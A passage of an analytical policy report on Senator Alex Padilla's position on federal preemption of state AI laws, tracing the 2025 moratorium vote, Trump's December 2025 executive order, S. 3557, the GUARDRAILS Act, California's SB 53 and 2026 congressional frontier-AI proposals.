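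The arithmetic also supports her doubts about the tally. The amendment needed only a simple majority, so four Republican votes were enough if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported it. Blackburn and Collins sponsored it, and Paul, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had opposed the moratorium earlier in June. Once Blackburn left the deal, the moratorium had probably lost, so its remaining supporters had little to gain by defending it in a recorded vote.

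Cruz wrote the Senate provision and voted to remove it, but he still supported a moratorium and included one in a new legislative framework for AI in September 2025. Other Republicans had reason to sympathise with him, since the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had backed the pause. Microsoft and Meta had made it a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). A vote on the Cruz–Blackburn compromise would have measured the Senate's support for preemption much better. Cruz said the compromise would have passed easily, but he withdrew it before a vote.

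Still, Alvarez's explanation is incomplete. Blackburn had voiced concerns in May, and on 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican in the House, called the House version "a violation of state rights". Both spoke before Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money. They objected to the loss of state power, and redrafting the measure to satisfy the Byrd rule could not have resolved that objection. The opposition was broad and included conservatives, as Markey said, but he was wrong to count all 99 votes as part of it. Even Cantwell said after the vote that it would allow senators to work on "a new federal framework" for AI. Brett Guthrie, who had introduced the House ban, stated his aim more bluntly: "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end."

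Padilla voted to strike the moratorium, as his remarks in June had suggested he would. The amendment took the provision out of a budget bill, as he had asked. But neither his vote nor those remarks made clear whether he objected to preemption itself. He was not one of the amendment's sponsors. Cantwell and Markey had argued for striking the moratorium for several weeks, and they gained the Republican partner they needed when Blackburn changed her mind.

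## Padilla's position on later attempts to override state AI laws

After the July 2025 vote removed the moratorium from one bill, Ted Cruz soon promised to bring it back in another. His September framework paired it with the SANDBOX Act, which would allow the suspension of federal rules that AI companies identified as obstacles, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). Together, the two measures would have loosened both state and federal rules.

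Republican leaders next tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes this defense bill every year, so members often use it to carry measures that would struggle alone. Unlike a reconciliation bill, it can be filibustered, so Republicans would have needed some Democratic votes to pass it with preemption included. By 3 December the attempt had failed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and co-chair of the House AI task force, told a conference that the provision "was not going to get in", as Saxena reported in *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). The AI provisions in the NDAA that Congress passed that month dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

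Padilla had voted against the Senate's version of the NDAA in October because of the deployment of troops in US cities, so the vote is not evidence of his views on AI.

### How the executive order works

On 11 December, eight days after Lieu spoke, President Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Until Congress passed one, the administration would "check the most onerous and excessive laws" in the states.

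Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

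The second tool was federal funding. A state with a law on the list would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment funds", the part of the broadband money not meant for building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Trump also told other agencies to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify for those grants by agreeing not to enforce it during the grant period. Cruz had tried to impose a similar funding condition in June, but his required a vote in Congress.

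The Federal Communications Commission was also to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that such laws force companies to deceive their users.

Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft was to exempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most aspects of data centers and computing infrastructure, and on the state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still put one on its list.

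None of this repealed any state law. An executive order directs the executive branch, and it can displace state law only where Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power. Congress had recently failed twice to pass a statute overriding state AI laws. California's AI laws therefore remained in force on 12 December, and the administration needed a judge to block them or a state to back down.

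On 9 April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to stop Colorado's broad AI law, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and that the court blocked it three days later. Legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. They had wanted to rewrite the law long before Trump signed the order, so the lawsuit was not the only cause. Still, the episode shows how a state can lose a law under the order even though the order cannot repeal it.

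### Padilla's statement on the order

Padilla issued his fullest comment on the subject the day the order was signed, in *Padilla Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Undermining California’s AI Leadership* (Office of Senator Alex Padilla). In June he had objected mainly to procedure, but he now focused on what the states stood to lose, accusing the administration of "attacking state leadership and basic safeguards in one fell swoop".

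Padilla began by arguing that no place in the country knew the promise of AI better than California. He said this was why the state led the industry and had been able "to work collaboratively" on some of the country's strongest consumer protections. He attributed both the industry and the rules to the state's familiarity with the technology, and did not claim that regulation had made California's companies successful. His argument requires only that the industry and the rules can coexist.

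His office's introduction to the release described the order as "seeking to block or undo all state regulation of the artificial intelligence industry". "All" is an overstatement. The order targets laws that conflict with Trump's policy, and it allows the Commerce Department to name state laws that promote innovation as well as those that obstruct it. But the office had some reason for alarm, because almost any duty on an AI company is a burden, and the order has no test for how much burden is too much, leaving that decision to the officials who compile the list.

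Padilla's office correctly wrote that the order was "seeking to" override state law, while other Democrats described it as though it had already done so. The headline of *Sen. Schiff Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff) described the order as "preempting" state safeguards, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, later called it "Trump's AI Moratorium" in the title of a press release.

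Padilla was right that safeguards were at risk, and California's disclosure laws seem especially vulnerable. The order singles out compelled disclosure as a possible First Amendment problem and directs the Federal Communications Commission to work on a competing federal standard. The AI Transparency Act is a disclosure law, and large parts of SB 243, the companion chatbot law, also require disclosure.

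In the same statement, Padilla said that to "truly unleash innovation", the administration should strengthen federal agencies, invest in research universities and develop talent, "both American and foreign born". These policies would promote AI, but none would replace a state safeguard, and a government could adopt them all and still override every state AI law. It is unclear what he wanted the stronger agencies to do, since the sentence is about innovation and does not mention oversight.

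Padilla based his defense of state AI laws on California's record, an argument another senator could accept without believing that state law should always prevail. Schiff came closer to a general principle when he defended "a state's right to protect its own citizens". Padilla did not call for a federal AI law or say what one should contain. Unlike Ed Markey, he did not call the order illegal.

### Testing the claim on SB 53

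SB 53 is a good test of whether strict rules and a leading industry can coexist, because it applies to that industry's central companies. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. In July 2025 he expanded it into a transparency bill for the largest AI developers, using recommendations from an expert group that Newsom had convened, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). The group's motto was "trust, but verify". Newsom signed the bill that September. It requires the developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

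SB 53 fits Padilla's description of collaborative lawmaking, though critics saw the collaboration differently. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill and gave up provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied against it. If that is right, SB 53 shows that California's industry can tolerate a rule it helped to soften, but it is weaker evidence that the industry could tolerate the stricter law critics wanted.

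Trump's case against state rules does not fit SB 53 very well either. He argued that a patchwork is hardest on start-ups, but SB 53's main duties fall on the largest developers. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws based, like SB 53, on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another think tank, describes signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state laws.

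Other California laws would be a harder test of the claim. According to WilmerHale, the state's chamber of commerce argued that SB 947, the 2026 law on automated discipline and dismissal, had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" that would make compliance hard for employers. Compliance costs fall on ordinary businesses that use AI, in every trade, so the success of a few San Francisco laboratories cannot show that those costs are small.

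California kept legislating after the order, and on 31 August 2026, the last day of the session, legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills. By signing two of them, Newsom made California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a system of independent AI audits. AI companies had collaborated with Sacramento, but while Newsom was considering the last of the bills, leading AI executives were in Washington to endorse Trump's plan for the industry to regulate itself.

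### The States' Right to Regulate AI Act

Padilla's only legislative step against the order was to co-sponsor S. 3557, the U.S. Senate's *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025), which Markey introduced on 17 December 2025. Apart from its title, the bill has one clause, which bars the use of federal funds to "implement, administer, or enforce" the order.

The clause would affect most of the order, because almost everything in it requires paid staff. The Justice Department could not run the task force, the Commerce Department could not compile its list of onerous laws, and no agency could spend money on writing or enforcing the grant conditions. The two regulators would also have to stop any work on their assignments that depended on the order.

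The bill would leave the order in place but without funding. A private company could still sue a state, as xAI did, and the Justice Department might argue that it could join such a case under its ordinary powers. Congress could also still pass a preemption law. Despite its title, the bill gives states no new right to regulate AI. It protects them from one president's order and takes no position on what Congress should do.

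Markey also filed the text as an amendment to the Senate's spending legislation, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026). Padilla had said in June that AI regulation did not belong in a budget bill, but a ban on spending federal money is an ordinary subject for a spending bill. The Senate also usually needs 60 votes to pass a spending bill, so Democrats could not have forced the amendment through alone.

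The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and it had not advanced by spring 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 3557*. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* judged Republican support unlikely, even though many Republicans in Congress agreed that states should be able to regulate AI while there was no federal standard. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025*, lists no Republicans among the ten co-sponsors, who were nine Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Markey was still urging Congress to pass the bill in March, according to a statement from his office, *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order* (2026). The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

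### The White House framework and the GUARDRAILS Act

Padilla does not appear to have commented publicly on the NDAA attempt or on any of the federal proposals that followed in 2026. The White House published the first of these, the legislative recommendations that Trump had ordered, on 20 March. It asked Congress to preempt "unduly burdensome" state AI laws while leaving room for some generally applicable laws and for states' own use of AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). It also advised against creating a new AI regulator.

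Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, but state lawmakers criticized it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) noted that it set Washington against Republican as well as Democratic states. The administration had also directly pressed Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah to drop AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Marsha Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium the previous summer, was the first senator to publish a federal framework as legislative text. She had said then that federal protections must come before preemption, so her draft was at least partly consistent with her earlier position.

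On 26 March Schatz introduced the U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026), which would go further than S. 3557 by declaring that the order "shall have no force or effect" as well as denying it funding. Padilla was not among the five Democrats who joined as original co-sponsors. Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026) still listed the same five that spring.

Padilla's absence from the original sponsors of the GUARDRAILS Act means little. None of the 11 senators behind S. 3557 was an original sponsor of the Act, and Schatz had been working on a separate bill since the winter. Padilla had already backed a measure that would have had nearly the same practical effect.

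### Democrats who would accept a national standard

Lieu was among the sponsors of the House version of the GUARDRAILS Act, according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). Yet he had told the December conference that he was not against preemption. He called a patchwork of state laws "not ideal" and inefficient, and wanted Congress to replace it with a "reasonable standard", but insisted that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing". He thought states were justified in stepping in until Congress acted. Saxena reported that he was drafting a comprehensive bill that would combine proposals with support in both parties, including a duty to disclose when people are dealing with an automated system.

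Maria Cantwell took a similar position. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, she objected to "overly broad preemption" that would leave consumers without protection against AI-powered fraud and deepfakes. Her objection left room for narrower preemption, and she asked for "a bipartisan national AI framework" that would support innovation and protect consumers.

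Lieu sponsored a bill to repeal the order but was open to preemption, so Padilla could also be open to it even though he supported a bill to defund the order. His record is therefore weaker evidence that he opposes preemption in general. Unlike Lieu and Cantwell, however, Padilla has not said what he would want in return.

### From three years of preemption to none

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, who had opposed it, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, helped release it. The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

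Unlike the moratorium, the draft would also impose federal duties on AI companies. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted other provisions, such as voluntary federal testing of models and disclosure of mass layoffs linked to AI.

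California would still have lost some of its laws. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the part of the AI Transparency Act on watermarks. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Most of SB 243 would probably have survived, since it governs how companies operate chatbots rather than how they develop the underlying models.

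Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

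Neither of Padilla's objections from June 2025 would apply to this draft, because it was a separate bill that members of both parties had negotiated. His December complaint about "basic safeguards" might still apply, depending on whether he thought the federal duties were a fair exchange for the state ones.

Obernolte and Trahan soon introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan later revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

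By 4 December 2026 it was one of three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

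Under any of the three bills, California could keep SB 53 and add to it, so a senator could support both national rules and strong state laws. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.
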